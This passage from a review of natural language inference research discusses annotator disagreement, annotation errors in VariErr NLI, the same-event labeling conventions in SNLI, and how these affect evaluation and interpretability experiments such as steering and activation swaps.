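KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. It is 0 if the two are identical. For comparison, a separate group of 100 people labelled a sample of 200 items from each set.

| Source of the prediction | Distance, SNLI items | Distance, MultiNLI items | Matches new majority, SNLI | Matches new majority, MultiNLI |
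|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for each label | 0.383 | 0.302 | – | – |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.221 | 0.311 | 79% | 64% |
| Another 100 people | 0.061 | 0.070 | 94% | 86% |

On the MultiNLI items, none of the models matched the distribution of human votes better than assigning equal probability to every label did. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had found a similar mismatch in BERT, even on pairs where its top label agreed with the majority. Both studies tested encoders trained with one label per pair, so their results aren't estimates for current language models. *Lost in Inference* (2024) revisits how those newer models perform on NLI.

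The encoders' accuracy also fell from about 90% on the ChaosNLI items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Nie and colleagues infer that most of the common errors on the standard test sets involve disputed items. A researcher who looks for the internal cause of a model's mistakes on such data may therefore be studying many answers that a large share of people would accept.

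### Mistakes and legitimate readings

A vote count doesn't show whether an annotator who disagreed interpreted the item differently or clicked the wrong button. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by asking annotators for reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 MultiNLI items from ChaosNLI, with several labels allowed per item, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label. The explanations were shown without names. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it rejects their own explanation for it.

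In one example, the premise is that "they made little effort" to convert local inhabitants despite the Jesuit presence in Asia, and the hypothesis is that the Jesuit presence helped to convert them. One annotator chose entailment, with an explanation about a speaker who does not understand, which fits neither sentence. All four annotators, including the one who wrote the explanation, later rejected it.

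| Label | Distinct labels in round one | Kept by at least one person who gave them | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 263 | 210 | 20% |
| Neutral | 403 | 380 | 6% |
| Contradiction | 212 | 159 | 25% |
| All | 878 | 749 | 15% |

Even without the errors, an item has 1.5 labels on average, so mistakes explain only part of the disagreement. These items were selected for disagreement, so ordinary NLI data should have fewer labels per item.

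Weber-Genzel and colleagues also report that annotators identified errors in 188 items. They can't be using their own definition of an error here, because only 129 labels meet it. The figure probably counts every item in which an annotator rejected their own explanation, even if the label remained valid because another annotator stood by their explanation for it.

Another of their examples shows a further weakness in the definition. In the premise, newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and in the hypothesis they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction and later withdrew it, although two colleagues found the explanation sensible. The label counts as an error because only that annotator had chosen it. People who read their colleagues' reasons may abandon a defensible minority reading, and the procedure records this in the same way as a corrected slip.

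*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) applies a statistical model of measurement error to the same data. Because the annotators returned for a second round, the model can estimate how difficult each item is and how individual annotators consistently differ. In tests by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, GPT-4 was better at finding the errors than the other automatic systems but worse than people. Newer models may do better, but a researcher who uses one to check generated pairs would still need human judgements to find out.

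### One event or two

*Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) sorts the sources of disagreement into ten categories under three headings: uncertain sentence meaning, incomplete guidelines and annotator behaviour. For controlled pairs, a particularly important gap in the guidelines is whether the premise and hypothesis describe the same event, which linguists call *event coreference*.

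Glockner and colleagues give the example of "The president visited Alabama" and "The president visited Mississippi". Under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event, they contradict each other. Older textual-entailment datasets don't use this convention, so the pair would be labeled neutral there, since a president can visit both states.

When an edit replaces a term with another from the same category, the label depends on the labeling convention. Glockner and colleagues label their saxophone-and-guitar pair a contradiction, whereas Aljaafari and colleagues change "The company hired new engineers" to "The company hired new designers" and label the result neutral.

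A shared event isn't enough to make the saxophone pair a contradiction, because a man can hold two instruments at once. Glockner and colleagues add the assumption that the premise mentions the most prominent information in the event, so that it wouldn't leave out a guitar. The label can therefore depend on two separate conventions:

| Premise and hypothesis | Events may differ | Same event, premise may omit things | Same event, premise is complete |
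|---|---|---|---|
| A boat sank in the Pacific. / A boat sank in the Atlantic. | neutral | contradiction | contradiction |
| The company hired three new engineers. / The company fired new engineers. | neutral | contradiction | contradiction |
| The company hired three new engineers. / The company hired new designers. | neutral | neutral | contradiction |
| The man is holding a saxophone. / The man is holding an electric guitar. | neutral | neutral | contradiction |

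Aljaafari and colleagues label the second hypothesis, their antonym example, a contradiction. Only the middle convention gives both that label and "neutral" for the designers. But the paper's possible-worlds definition doesn't assume that the premise and hypothesis describe the same event. A company can hire some engineers and fire others, so by that definition the antonym example should be neutral too.

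No single label works for every sibling swap. "Maria was born in Paris" and "Maria was born in Lyon" contradict each other under all three conventions if they are about the same Maria, because a person has only one birthplace. But "She is a singer" and "She is a dancer" can both be true of one person. The six-operation dataset labels all 300 of its sibling swaps "neutral", which would mislabel any pair like the one about Maria. Glockner and colleagues avoid the opposite mistake, labeling compatible sentences as contradictions, by selecting terms they consider mutually exclusive and having people check the results.

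Their check has its own problem, because they told workers to consider the two sentences as describing the same event and then asked whether the sentences describe the same event. If most workers said no, the label was contradiction. Taken literally, the instruction makes the answer always yes, so workers presumably judged whether both sentences *could* describe one event. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.61 for contradictions and 0.90 for entailments. It may have been lower for contradictions partly because some workers imagined, for example, a man with two instruments.

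The choice of convention can change the result of a steering experiment. Steering with the mean shift for sibling swaps nearly always produced "neutral" in Qwen2.5-3B, but rarely did in Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-1.7B. If the last two models treat a sibling as excluded, the edit itself moves them towards "contradiction", and steering with a direction that perfectly captured the edit's effect would do the same. This would be scored as a failure, because only changes to "neutral" count. Researchers could check for this by reporting how each model answers the edited items without steering.

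The same conflict affects comparisons between studies. Glockner and colleagues label the example about the president a contradiction, but the PlaceA and PlaceB items in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* have the same form and their correct answer is "unknown". An encoder fine-tuned on SNLI has learned the same-event convention, so it could fail those items even if it represented the meaning of every word correctly.

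### Clear-cut items or distributions of judgements

Researchers can respond to disagreement by keeping only items whose label follows from stated logical rules. They can then write down an algorithm and derive one expected answer for every swap, as Geiger and colleagues did for MoNLI. This excludes many everyday inferences, which rest on what is likely, such as inferring that someone wearing headphones is listening to music. A mechanism found on artificial sentences about places called PlaceA may play little part in those inferences.

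Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe this as an old dispute. When researchers first defined the textual-entailment task, some wanted precise rules for which inferences count, while others wanted to model whatever an ordinary reader would infer. SNLI and MultiNLI follow the second approach, but most interventions need labels based on precise rules.

Annotators can also disagree when a dataset covers only one phenomenon. *Complement coercion* occurs in sentences such as "She began the book", where the reader must infer an activity like reading or writing. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) attributes annotators' disagreements about such sentences to the difficulty of imagining a different scenario. It also suggests that a focused dataset reveals disagreements that go unnoticed in a large mixed one. Researchers therefore can't assume that their rules match people's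 readings, and need to collect several independent judgements.

Dropping every item on which annotators disagree could also leave a dataset with stronger artefacts than the original. Agreement may be highest where the wording reveals the label, for instance through "nobody" or "no". Researchers would need to rerun a hypothesis-only baseline after the filtering.

The other reply is to evaluate models against the full distribution of human judgements, which Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend, as do Nie and colleagues. This avoids an arbitrary gold label for items like the parachute one, and it lets researchers test whether a model's uncertainty rises on items people disagree about. But it is expensive. The six-operation dataset has 3,600 items in 1,800 pairs, so collecting 100 labels for each item would take 360,000 judgements. Nie and colleagues paid up to 50 cents for ten judgements, and at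 that rate the labels would cost up to $18,000.

For interpretability, a distribution has a more basic drawback, because it describes a group rather than a way of reasoning. A 50–50 split can mean that people are sure but divided, or that everyone is unsure. A model that consistently follows one of the two readings would score poorly, although half the people reason as it does. A model that understands neither reading could score better by spreading its probability evenly, as the MultiNLI results show. Scoring models against the distribution also rewards them for reproducing human mistakes, such as the Jesuit one.

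Clear-cut items are therefore better for swaps and steering, provided that people have checked the labels. Label distributions are more useful for deciding which items to trust and for testing whether a mechanism found on clear cases also operates on disputed ones.

Researchers could also study why people's inferences differ. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that this matters as much as modelling how their labels are distributed. When people disagree because they assume different conventions, the prompt can state which one applies. If the prompt says that the premise lists everyone the company hired that month, "The company hired new designers" contradicts the premise about engineers, assuming that no engineer is also a designer. If the prompt says that the company may have hired other people too, the label is neutral.

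The two versions form a minimal pair, with the same premise and hypothesis but different conventions. Swapping a model's internal states between them would test whether the model represents the convention separately from the relation between "engineers" and "designers".
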